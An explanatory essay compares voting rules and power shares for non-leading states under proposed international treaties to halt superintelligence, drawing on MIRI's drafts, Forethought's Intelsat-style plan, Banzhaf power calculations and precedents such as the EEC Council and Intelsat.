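# Voting rights for non-leading states in an institution that halts advanced AI

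## What a halt institution would decide, and how voting rules share power

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that would outperform people at almost every intellectual task. A halt on superintelligence is an agreement among states not to build such a system, or let anyone on their territory build one, at least until researchers know how to make it safe. A *halt institution* is an international body that would run this agreement by counting chips, visiting data centres, deciding which kinds of training remain legal and judging accusations of cheating. No such institution exists, nor does a treaty to create one, but researchers have published draft treaties that differ a good deal in the votes they would give states.

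The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence to end in catastrophe if anyone builds it with present methods, published one of these drafts in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* explains that the draft would control AI mainly through the amount of computing used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need monitoring, and those above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Post-training, the later adjustment of an existing model, would be illegal above 10²³ FLOP. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, beginning with GPT-4, so the legal maximum would be less than a tenth of what GPT-4 took.

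The *leading states* are those where companies develop frontier AI, today the United States and China. All others are *non-leading states*. The halt would bind them too, and although most have no frontier laboratory to close, it would depend on them, partly because they can host chips. MIRI's draft covers any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, a common AI chip made by NVIDIA. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory may own about that many. Almost any government could afford them, and so could a company that had lost permission to train its models at home and was looking for another country to train them in.

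Some non-leading states also hold parts of the chip industry that nobody can replace quickly. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Much of the high-bandwidth memory, another bottleneck, comes from South Korea. An agreement that controls AI through hardware therefore needs these three places nearly as much as it needs the leaders. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, however, so a rule that gives votes to states would leave it out.

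Finally, a state can refuse to join. If such a state is trying to build superintelligence, MIRI's draft permits trade restrictions, visa bans, appeals to the UN Security Council and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military operations. All of these are burdensome and some are dangerous, so the states that want the halt have good reason to want others to join willingly.

An obvious objection to a halt run by the two leading states is that it would be a cartel. They would agree to stop competing, keep the models and chips they already have, and forbid other states to catch up. If they alone decided when to loosen the limits, they could also choose the timing and exemptions that suit their own companies.

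### The politics of late 2026

By September 2026, legislators in both the United States and Britain had proposed bills to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Governments have mostly asked for less. On September 21, a group of 22 political leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They urge UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The signatories come from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the Netherlands. The United States, China, Japan and South Korea are not represented. The signatories also want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", a condition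 that is likely to matter as much to non-leading states as the oversight itself.

The leading states are not close to creating such an institution. At the UN General Assembly the day after the call appeared, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that wants a halt to the most dangerous capabilities. That month Trump signed an accord on superintelligence with six AI companies, but it is voluntary and deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). In early October he turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

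On November 30 two further proposals came out within hours of each other. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, outlined legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. The law would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to work on its successor, as Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026) reports. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait for its own models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The proposal would slow AI development, not halt it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly for fear that authoritarian states would develop advanced AI first. Under the essay's plan, democratic governments and industry would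 set the pace, with some coordination between Washington and Beijing and continued controls on chip exports. Most non-leading states would presumably have little say in it.

The other proposal came from a non-leading state. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: people keep control of AI and can step in when it goes wrong, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts check their work, and the technology serves the public. The G20 includes both leading states and several middle powers, but it leaves out most of the world's states. The compact is so far a set of principles with no body to enforce them, so there are no votes to allocate.

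### Four decisions

Most votes in a halt institution would concern four kinds of decisions, and non-leading states would have different interests in each.

The most urgent of these decisions is whether to order an inspection. Under MIRI's draft, which borrows the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member asks for a neutral examination of a facility at short notice, and a council approves it. The state that owns the facility may resist because it has something to hide, but it may also have honest reasons, since inspectors who can tell what a data centre is computing can learn commercial and military secrets. A non-leading state that hosts foreign companies' servers would also face complaints from those companies.

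The institution would also have to tighten limits from time to time, for instance by lowering the ceiling on training or banning another line of research. MIRI's draft would restrict research on more efficient AI chips and new ways to fabricate them, which is central to the businesses of Taiwan's TSMC and the Netherlands' ASML. A vote to tighten could therefore cost Taiwan or the Netherlands, which have no frontier laboratories, more than it costs many states with AI companies of their own.

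The institution would also decide whether to relax limits, either for everyone or through an exemption for a single project. MIRI's draft allows specialised training runs for narrow safety or medical purposes, and forbidding them would be strange. Yet an exemption is also the easiest way to restart the AI race covertly. A leading state with the best engineers and the most chips gains most from a general loosening, while a poor state may care only about a particular exemption, such as one for a model that diagnoses a disease common in its hospitals.

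Finally, the institution would set its budget and decide how to share benefits. The budget pays for inspectors, sensors and secure facilities. The benefits are what members get in return for their restraint, such as access to the AI systems that remain legal, computing time or technical training. Non-leading states would contribute little to the budget and want a large share of the benefits, so the two should be negotiated together even where a treaty splits them into separate votes.

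### What happens when a vote fails

A voting rule determines who can pass a measure and who can block one. The effect of blocking a measure depends on the *default outcome*, which is what remains in force when no decision passes. In a halt institution, the default works in opposite directions for different decisions.

| Decision | Example | If the vote fails | Effect on the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
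| Order an inspection | A visit to a data centre at short notice | Nobody looks inside | Weaker at once |
| Tighten limits | A training ceiling below 10²⁴ FLOP | The old ceiling stays | Weaker over time |
| Relax limits or grant an exemption | One medical model above the ceiling | The old ceiling stays | Unchanged |
| Set the budget and share benefits | Pay for inspectors; give members access to legal AI | No new money, and benefits stay where they are | Weaker as staff leave and members lose interest |

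Suppose the blocking minority, the smallest group of members able to stop a decision, is a third of the members for every decision. If they block a relaxation, the halt continues and the only harm is the loss of any benefits the relaxation would have brought. If they block an inspection, a suspected cheat gains time. A state that wants safeguards against the leaders can therefore have a strong veto over relaxation at little risk to the halt, but the same veto over inspections would be dangerous.

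The second row of the table needs a qualification, because a fixed ceiling becomes less strict over time. Better algorithms and hardware reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability, which is why MIRI's draft restricts research and lets technical staff revise the ceilings. If researchers halved the computing needed each year (a rate invented for illustration), then three years after the signing a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had originally taken 8 × 10²⁴. The halt would therefore loosen if members failed to agree on a lower ceiling, even if none voted to loosen it. How fast this happened would depend on how well the research restrictions held, and nobody has tried to enforce such restrictions on AI.

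Drafters can choose what happens when the council fails to decide, and sometimes this matters more than the number of votes. MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body change key thresholds in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, so a deadlocked council would let a tighter limit expire. A treaty could instead keep the emergency limit until the council voted it down. The draft does something similar for data centres, requiring a facility to close without a further vote if inspectors cannot verify what its chips are doing. For inspections the equivalent is a *reverse voting rule*, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a stated majority votes to stop it.

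Defaults that favour the halt put small states with few allies at a disadvantage, because a state facing an inspection or closure must find a majority to stop it, which is harder for them than for the United States or China.

### Voting weight and voting power

Some international bodies give each member one vote, while others give larger members more. A member's *voting weight* is its share of all votes. Its *voting power* is how often its vote changes the result. The two can differ widely, so negotiators who bargain only over weight may win votes that give their state no power.

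The most common measure of voting power is the Banzhaf index. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, sets out the calculation. List every possible coalition, meaning every set of members that might vote yes together. A coalition wins if its combined weight reaches the *threshold*, the share of votes that a decision needs. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. Count the coalitions in which each member is critical, then divide each member's count by the total for all members:

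βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

Here ηᵢ is the number of coalitions in which member i is critical, n is the number of members, and βᵢ is member i's share of the power.

A council might have three members, A, B and C, with weights of 50, 49 and 1 and a threshold of 51. They can form eight coalitions, including the empty one, and three of these win.

| Winning coalition | Combined weight | Critical members |
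|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

In the coalition of all three, the measure still passes if B leaves, with 51 votes, or if C leaves, with 99. It fails only if A leaves, because 50 votes remain. So A is critical three times and B and C once each, and their shares of the power are 60%, 20% and 20%. B has 49 times the weight of C but the same power, because each can affect the result only by supplying the votes A lacks.

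If the threshold rises by a single vote, to 52, A and C together fall short, and nothing passes without both A and B. A and B then have 50% of the power each and C has none, although the weights haven't changed. A promise of "at least one per cent of the votes" therefore means little to a small state until it knows the threshold.

Something similar happened in 1958 in the Council of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. France, West Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could make a difference only if the other states in favour held exactly 11 votes between them. This was impossible because all their weights were even, so every coalition that won with Luxembourg would have won without it. On the Banzhaf index, each of the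 three large states had 23.8% of the power, and Belgium and the Netherlands had 14.3% each. Luxembourg had no power, although it held almost 6% of the votes.

Petróczy calls Luxembourg's position probably the most famous case of a vote without influence, even though Luxembourg had a quarter of West Germany's votes and well under a hundredth of its people. The treaty did give Luxembourg some influence when the Council acted without a Commission proposal, because the 12 votes then had to come from at least four states, and Luxembourg could be the fourth beside the three large ones. A second vote would have given it influence on Commission proposals too, because two large states and Belgium together held 10 votes and Luxembourg could have supplied the missing 2.

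Adjusting voting weights can also have the opposite of the intended effect. Petróczy cites a 1978 proof by Fischer and Schotter that every weighted voting system with seven or more voters allows a paradox in which a member loses weight but gains power. The proof would apply to a halt institution, which would have many more than seven members.

The index treats every coalition as equally likely, as if each member voted by tossing a coin, but real states have allies, debts and grudges. A vote that is often critical on paper may belong to a government that would never dare to use it against Washington or Beijing. The index therefore measures only what the rules allow, before any diplomacy begins. It also combines the ability to pass a measure with the ability to block one, although the default outcome makes these different. In the council of three, A belongs to every winning coalition, so it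 can block any measure alone, whereas B and C must act together to block A. A's 60% share of power does not by itself show that A has this veto.

### Decision costs and exploitation costs

A high threshold protects members who might lose a vote, but requiring everyone to agree would make decisions slower and harder to reach. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes gave the standard account of this trade-off in 2014, which Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) quotes. Raising the threshold increases *decision costs*, the time and bargaining needed to reach a decision, because more states must agree. It also reduces *exploitation costs*, which are what members lose when others outvote them, because fewer states can end up on the losing side.

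Petróczy uses a measure from the sociologist James Coleman that roughly quantifies the first half of this trade-off. It defines a body's power to act as the number of winning coalitions divided by the number of all coalitions. In the council of three, this power is three in eight with a threshold of 51, two in eight with a threshold of 52, and one in eight if all must agree. Under unanimity it halves with every new member, so with twenty members only about one coalition in a million can pass anything. Unanimous bodies do take decisions, because states that negotiate do not vote at random, but each state that gains a veto still makes action harder for all the others.

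Posner and Sykes expect strict voting rules where members differ widely in what they stand to gain or lose, and looser ones where members have similar stakes. On that reasoning, a halt institution would get strict rules, because two states would give up a lead, a few would restrict a profitable chip industry, and most would renounce something they never had. Past practice also suggests strict rules. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, reports that about 45% of intergovernmental organisations after the Second World War used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes. It also reports that security organisations were more likely than others to require unanimity. Forethought describes its overview as a rough note that draws heavily on conversations with language models, so the figures are best taken as approximate.

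International technical unions set an older precedent for looser voting rules. They began to decide by majority in the nineteenth century, when most states held that nobody could bind them against their will. Their authority was narrow, and the experts who staffed them accepted being outvoted more readily than diplomats did. Some of a halt institution's work, such as revising a FLOP ceiling, looks like the work of a technical union, but it would also have to do things these unions did not, such as sending inspectors into a military data centre.

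Posner and Sykes also treat the use of different voting rules for different decisions as one of the basic choices in designing an institution, and this seems the most useful part of their scheme for a halt. Slow and difficult agreement is tolerable, even welcome, in a vote to relax limits, because delay keeps the halt in place and protects the states that a hasty majority would outvote. In a vote to inspect, delay gives a cheating state the time it needs. The budget falls between the two, since an institution can survive one late budget but not many.

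Their theory also fits a halt badly where they predict looser voting rules among patient states, meaning those that give more weight to the future. The likely reason for the prediction is that a patient state will accept losing a vote today if it expects to win others later. But a mistaken vote to relax limits on superintelligence might leave no later votes. This is a reason for a high threshold for relaxing limits, even among states that otherwise trust each other, and it does not depend on the cartel objection.

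### What legitimacy means

Both kinds of cost affect whether states will obey, but they do not determine whether states should. In the sense that matters for a halt, an institution is *legitimate* if its members have good reason to treat its decisions as binding even when they lose the vote. Legitimacy is therefore more than power. It is also more than approval, since a state may dislike a decision and still have good reason to comply. Surveys and experiments can address the separate question of whether votes make governments and citizens see an institution as legitimate.

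Those reasons can come from fair procedure, results or consent. Procedure is fair if the states bound by a rule have a real part in making it, can see how the institution reached its decision and know that the same rule applies to powerful states. Results provide a reason if the institution prevents superintelligence better than any realistic alternative, without imposing too great a burden. Consent requires that states have agreed to the institution's authority, still agree and have a workable way to leave. MIRI's draft lets a state withdraw on twelve months' notice, during which it must cooperate in steps to ensure that it cannot build superintelligence afterwards.

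The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane combined similar elements in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006): the continuing consent of democratic states, benefits that states could not obtain without the institution, and integrity, meaning that the institution keeps to its own procedures and goals. They thought state consent was not enough, partly because many governments do not speak for their people and partly because weak states may have little choice.

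The three sources of legitimacy can easily conflict in a halt. A council of two leading states might act quickly and prevent a disaster while giving other states no say. An assembly of all states might follow an impeccable procedure but never order an inspection. Consent is the easiest of the three to observe, because states either ratify a treaty or stay out, but a government that signs under threat of sanctions may not consider the voting rules fair.

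## Three draft AI treaties and the votes they give

The two most detailed draft treaties to halt superintelligence share most of their text, including the limits on training and chips. They differ most over who governs. One would create a council of fifteen states and a conference in which every member has a vote, while the other would leave nearly every decision to the United States and China.

The older draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared online in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Two months later, MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), kept most of the older draft's technical rules but replaced its institutions.

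### The book's council of fifteen

The book's draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency, with a structure copied from the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each member would have one vote in a Conference of the Parties, which would set overall policy, adopt the budget and elect members of an Executive Council. The Council would approve inspections, appoint a Director-General and oversee the technical staff.

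Five of the Council's fifteen seats would belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. The other ten would go to states elected by region for two-year terms. Each council member would have one vote and no veto.

The drafters chose the five because they were also the original nuclear-weapon states, without which the Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably have failed. They also name the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. But the five suit nuclear weapons better than AI. Britain, France and Russia would have permanent votes although none of them leads in AI, while the Netherlands and South Korea, which the halt needs because of their roles in the chip industry, would have to stand for election. The two leading states would hold only two of the fifteen votes, or 13%.

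An inspection needs a majority. If this means a majority of the whole Council, eight members could send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre against the wishes of all five permanent members. To block an inspection, the United States would have to persuade seven other members not to vote for it.

Members could block an inspection more easily by staying away, because the Council also needs a quorum of two-thirds, or ten members. Six members could stop a vote this way even though they would lose it if they attended. The five permanent members would need only one ally to do this, since the ten elected members are exactly a quorum. If "majority" means a majority of those present, six members could also order an inspection at a meeting of ten. A treaty would have to settle this, and it would be safer to let votes on inspections go ahead whatever the attendance.

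An exemption needs two-thirds of the Council, or ten of its fifteen votes, and the Director-General must judge the activity safe. The ten elected members could therefore exempt a medical model from the ceiling against all five permanent members, but only if they were unanimous, because a single elected member could join the five to form a blocking minority of six. Ten states from different places will rarely all agree on something the great powers oppose, so the power would probably matter more as a bargaining threat than in votes.

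The draft makes it easier to raise the ceiling for everyone than to exempt one project. The technical staff can change definitions and thresholds if a simple majority of the Council approves. If the staff proposed it, eight votes could lift the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, while exempting a single model for reading X-rays would take ten. A general loosening is far more dangerous and should need more votes. As a remedy, the drafters suggest in their notes using different procedures for different definitions, depending on how much each one matters and how quickly it may need to change.

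Most states would seldom sit on the Council. If all 193 UN members joined, 188 would compete for the ten elected seats. Five of those seats would fall vacant each year, so even with equal rotation a state would serve two years in about every 38. In the other years it would vote only in the Conference, which can set policy but cannot order an inspection. The Conference would also adopt the budget, to which all members contribute on a scale derived from the UN's. The draft gives no threshold for Conference votes. If a simple majority were enough, states that pay very little could set the budget for the few that pay most of it.

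The amendment rule gives small states their best protection. Every party must accept any change to the voting procedures or to the purposes of the main articles. When the Council recommends an amendment, silence counts as acceptance, but one rejection within ninety days defeats it. A state that had never held a council seat could therefore stop the great powers from rewriting the rules in their favour, but it could also stop all the other parties from fixing a rule that had turned out badly, such as the quorum.

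### MIRI's council of two

MIRI's draft has an Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, but no conference with votes. By May 2026, MIRI was describing the Council's membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" these two countries. The Council can adopt a measure only if both agree, and either country can veto a decision by the technical body. The Council may invite other states of its choosing to its discussions and share sensitive information with them, but they have no vote.

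| Matter | The book's draft | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Order an inspection | Majority of 15 council members | The US and China both agree |
| Allow training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The agency reviews it; 30 days' silence counts as approval | US and Chinese inspectors both approve in writing |
| Exempt a project from the ceiling | Two-thirds of the Council, if the Director-General judges it safe | The technical body, unless the US or China vetoes |
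| Change the ceiling | The technical staff, with a majority of the Council | The technical body, unless the US or China vetoes |
| Amend the treaty | Every party accepts | The US and China both agree |
| Pay the regular budget | All parties | Council members only |

The rule for medium-sized training runs would affect non-leading states most directly. Suppose a university in Nairobi wants to train a model on Swahili medical records using 2 × 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100s could do in about two weeks. Under MIRI's draft, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to visit the facility and approve the run in writing. Either could refuse or demand changes, and any complaint from Kenya would go to a council of the same two countries.

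Under the book's draft, Kenya would report the run to the agency, and the university could begin if it heard nothing for thirty days. The agency could extend its review as often as it liked, but Kenya could appeal to the Council against excessive delay. If nobody acted, the university could train its model under the book's draft but not under MIRI's.

American developers would also need China's approval, and Chinese developers would need America's, so the leading states would accept the same burden they impose. But they would also gain a veto over every other country's research, which no other country would have over theirs.

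Under MIRI's draft, the technical body must pass everything it receives or produces to the United States and China, without filtering it. Inspectors may examine code and data at a training facility but may not take data away. The book's agency, by contrast, would keep declared runs confidential unless it found a violation, and would then inform all parties. A German or Indian company could reasonably worry that under MIRI's draft the governments of its two strongest competitors would learn its methods.

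The mutual veto creates a more serious problem for inspections. Any party can request an inspection, but both council members must agree to it, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own data centres. The two states best able to build superintelligence would be the only ones able to keep inspectors out by voting.

Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this by having the United States and China each use their own intelligence agencies for verification. If the United States blocked an inspection, China would still have its satellites and informants, and could treat the refusal as a reason to leave. That may be enough for China, but it wouldn't reassure Kenya, which would have to rely on whatever the two leading states chose to share. Small states get some protection as hosts of inspections. The draft allows at most twenty challenge inspections a year in any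 one country, although the Council can change that limit, and the host must approve the inspectors.

The veto also affects the use of force. Both drafts let a party attack facilities as a last resort to stop a superintelligence project, and both have the Council review the attack afterwards. If the United States bombed a data centre in a third country, MIRI's council would apparently need American agreement to find the attack disproportionate. In the book's council, eight members could make that finding without American agreement.

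The two council members can amend MIRI's draft by themselves. Other parties may recommend amendments, which the Council need not adopt, and may attend a review conference every three years. In their notes, Scher and colleagues describe amendments as needing "substantial support from the parties", but the text requires only the two members' agreement. A state's obligations could therefore change without its consent after it joins.

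A state could withdraw, but during the twelve months' notice it would have to give up or disable its covered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Afterwards it could still face military action if it seemed to be pursuing superintelligence. For South Korea, withdrawal could mean losing a large part of its economy. The book's draft has almost the same exit terms, and there is good reason for them, since a state that could leave with its chips might start racing the next day. But these terms are easier to accept when a state can veto new obligations, as it can in the book's draft.

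MIRI's draft is generous to non-leading states in one respect, because only council members pay the regular budget. Kenya, for example, would contribute nothing to the inspections it hosted. It would also have no say over how many inspections there were or whether the institution had enough money. If the United States and China could not agree on a budget, nobody else would be obliged to cover the shortfall.

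### Whether two states would decide faster

Scher and colleagues have two main reasons for such a small council. They want it to reflect "underlying geopolitical realities", by which they mean that no agreement can work without the United States and China. They also argue that an agreement is most responsive and flexible when few states have to approve a change.

The drafters' own estimates partly support the argument about power. They calculated in late 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, Chinese companies would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. So the halt needs the two leading states first and the others soon after. The drafters expect the leaders to bring them in through influence, offers of security and access to AI, and sanctions if necessary.

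MIRI has also argued that a halt could succeed without worldwide membership if its coalition controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. The United States and China together do not control all of these, because TSMC is based in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. If votes should follow real power over AI, the Netherlands has a strong claim to one.

MIRI's draft allows the Council to expand to include states with "specific leverage over AI development". But each new member would get a full veto, which would halve the Council's power to act on Coleman's measure, so the leading states would have good reason to keep the Netherlands and South Korea out. A council that ordered inspections by majority could admit them and lose much less of its power to act. The draft's small membership therefore largely results from its voting rule.

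The argument about speed is also weaker than it seems. Half of all possible coalitions of the book's fifteen members can pass a measure by simple majority, compared with a quarter for MIRI's two members. The larger council does worse only on exemptions, which need ten votes and which 15% of coalitions can pass. In a crisis, two presidents could settle by telephone what fifteen delegations might argue about for a week, but the book's draft limits such arguments by allowing 24 hours to seek consensus before a vote. A telephone call also doesn't help if one president refuses, and refusal is most likely over the most important inspections, those of American and Chinese facilities.

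The mutual veto could also prevent the institution from lowering the ceiling as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability has been falling threefold each year. If the restrictions on research failed to slow this decline, either leading state could veto a lower ceiling, even if every other state wanted one.

The veto works well against loosening the limits. The drafters point out that pressure in one country to relax them would not be enough, because the other would have to agree. This would matter most if an election or a lobbying campaign changed one government's mind. But the veto gives no protection if the two countries agree to exempt each other's companies. Non-leading states would fear this sort of bargain, and they could not vote against it.

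The effect of a veto also depends on whether the halt has an end date. Neither draft sets one, so the halt continues until its members loosen it, and a veto for each leading state protects it. *A Narrow Path*, a proposal by the campaign group ControlAI, would instead begin with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. If such a moratorium expired automatically, the states that wanted to keep it would need the votes to extend it, and either leading state could end it by vetoing the extension.

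MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat, and finds the usual comparison with nonproliferation treaties lacking. This may explain why votes for other states have so small a part in MIRI's draft, since small members of a wartime alliance often let the strongest ones command. But those members expect the alliance to fight someone else. In a halt, the coalition could shut down a non-leading state's own data centre, which gives that state more reason to want a vote.

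The book's drafters also considered a two-country version. They note that a strong central agency needs more trust between its members, and that a bilateral system could meet both leaders' needs with less loss of autonomy. They chose the larger body to show what would be possible if governments around the world recognised the danger. Their draft therefore assumes that many governments are alarmed, while MIRI's can begin with two countries. It is still hard to see why the leading states, however alarmed, would accept two votes in fifteen when they could have MIRI's arrangement instead.

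Both drafts would have Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty and admit inspectors without becoming a party, much as it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. This is workable for verification, but it would leave Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, with obligations and no vote, even in the book's Conference.

Non-leading states could also use the technical rules in MIRI's draft without its council. In a proposal on the online forum LessWrong, eva b describes a coalition of middle powers that would use trade restrictions to press other states, including the superpowers, to join a verification system. eva b suggests Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft, which cover training, chips and research, as a possible system, but does not include Article III, which creates the council. Some of those articles would still need rewriting, since Article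 IV requires the American and Chinese inspectors.

### Votes for sale in "Intelsat for AGI"

Neither halt draft gives some states more votes than others within the same body. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) does, but the project's members would jointly build AGI and then superintelligence, and ban frontier training outside the project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would need the project's permission and oversight to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's ceiling.

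The plan, which Forethought calls work in progress, would therefore not halt advanced AI. Much of its effect on a state outside the project would be similar, though, because that state would have to give up frontier training or lose access to AI-related trade. Forethought modelled the plan on Intelsat, the organisation that set up a global communications satellite system in the 1960s.

The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to the semiconductor industry, so control of the supply chain does earn a state votes here. Forethought doesn't include Taiwan among the founders, to make it easier for China to join later, or China, because it presumes the United States would object. It admits that the group is "unrepresentative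 and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks a wider one may not be feasible.

States vote according to their shares in the project. The United States has 52% and the other eight founders have 15% together, an average of less than 2% each. Another 10% goes to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have neither attacked members nor trained frontier models without permission. Half of that 10% is divided equally among these countries and half by population. States, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only states can vote.

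Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major decisions include releasing a model, amending the treaty, enforcing its rules and declaring that a country is no longer in good standing. These need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block any of them. If everybody with shares could vote, it would have 52% of the votes and need nearly 15% more to pass a major decision. The eight other founders have just enough between them, with 15%.

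This changes if companies buy the shares that are for sale. Companies cannot vote, so if they bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the shares would carry votes. The United States' 52% shareholding would then give it 52/77 of the votes, or about 67.5%, slightly more than two-thirds. It would pass the first test on its own, although its shareholding had not changed.

It is also unclear whether the 10% of shares for countries in good standing would carry votes, and the results differ greatly depending on the answer. Forethought links votes to shares, but it reserves seats on the governing board for countries that have made more than 1% of the investment, and countries in good standing receive their shares without investing.

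| Shares that carry votes | Total | US share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| All, with states buying the 23% | 100% | 52.0% |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 90% | 57.8% |
| All except 23% bought by companies | 77% | 67.5% |
| Founders' shares only | 67% | 77.6% |

Companies must buy 22 of the 23 points before the United States reaches two-thirds if the 10% votes, but only 12 if it does not. In the first case, a few purchases by other states would keep the United States below two-thirds. The 23% also goes on sale in stages, and unsold shares presumably carry no votes. The United States would then begin with at least 67.5% of the votes and fall below two-thirds only as other states bought shares.

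All this assumes that the threshold is two-thirds of the votes that members can cast. If it were two-thirds of all shares, sales to companies would have the opposite effect. With only founders voting, 67% of the shares would carry votes and a major decision would need 66.7%, so almost any founder could block it. The plan doesn't specify which threshold applies, so the same purchase could give the United States control or give New Zealand a veto.

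The second test, agreement by two-thirds of the founders, is therefore the more reliable limit on American power. It requires six of the nine, so the United States would need five others, and any four founders could block a major decision. But this condition appears only in the main proposal. The treaty text in Forethought's appendix requires two-thirds of the votes and does not mention the founders. Under that text, the United States could amend the treaty alone if companies held enough of the shares.

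Even on the favourable reading, if all 184 UN members outside the founding group were in good standing, each would get only about 0.03% of the shares from the equal portion, plus a little more for population. Their main benefits would be cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Founders and larger investors could take these benefits away from a country by declaring it out of good standing.

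The eight smaller founders would have protections that do not depend on votes. Half of the computing would be outside the United States, and the leadership of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the founders would also hold separate parts of each encrypted model, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could use it. Forethought includes these measures in case the United States tries to take over the project. They would give New Zealand far more power to stop it than its tiny share of the votes would.

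A halt could use this idea, because a member that switches chips off endangers it much less than one that switches them on. Scher and colleagues mention several versions, including American and Chinese kill switches in each other's data centres, and moving important AI equipment to third countries that could seize or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. A non-leading state that hosted such equipment would have leverage even without a vote, but it would also become an obvious target in a crisis.

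### How the original Intelsat limited American power

The original Intelsat faced a similar imbalance. According to Forethought's overview of international organisations, the United States could have built a satellite system alone but gave up some control because it wanted the good publicity of an international one. Under the interim agreements of 1964, votes depended mainly on a country's telephone traffic. New members together could take at most 17% of the votes, and existing members' shares shrank in proportion, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%.

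That majority was not enough for fourteen important kinds of decision, including budgets, contracts and satellite launches. If members could not agree unanimously on these, the United States needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes, which it could not get without some European countries. After sixty days without agreement, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5%, which the United States could reach without any European country. So European countries could delay a launch and bargain over it, but they couldn't block it forever.

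A voting threshold that falls over time is useful where delay does harm. A halt institution might require two-thirds of its council to order an inspection on the first day and a simple majority after the third, so that objections were heard but could not give a cheating state months to hide the evidence. Using a falling threshold to loosen limits would be a mistake, since a state that wanted looser limits would only have to wait.

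Intelsat's rule, which required the United States plus 12.5%, would also have kept requiring 12.5% from others if the American share had grown. Forethought's fixed two-thirds threshold has no such requirement, so sales to companies can remove the need for other countries' votes. A halt institution with weighted votes would be safer with a rule like Intelsat's, provided it also required a minimum number of supporting states, because one rich ally might otherwise supply all the extra votes.

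Intelsat's interim agreements lasted until 1973, when members replaced them with permanent ones that limited the United States to 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. Forethought plans a similar renegotiation no later than five years after the project develops AGI, or in 2045 if that comes first. Forethought suggests that the other founders form a coalition before they negotiate with Washington, and it lists threats they could make, such as withholding chips or chipmaking machines. These threats are strongest while the United States still needs the chips to build AGI. If the permanent terms are negotiated afterwards, the other founders will have much less leverage and might do worse than Intelsat's members did.

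## Votes by economic size in the International Monetary Fund

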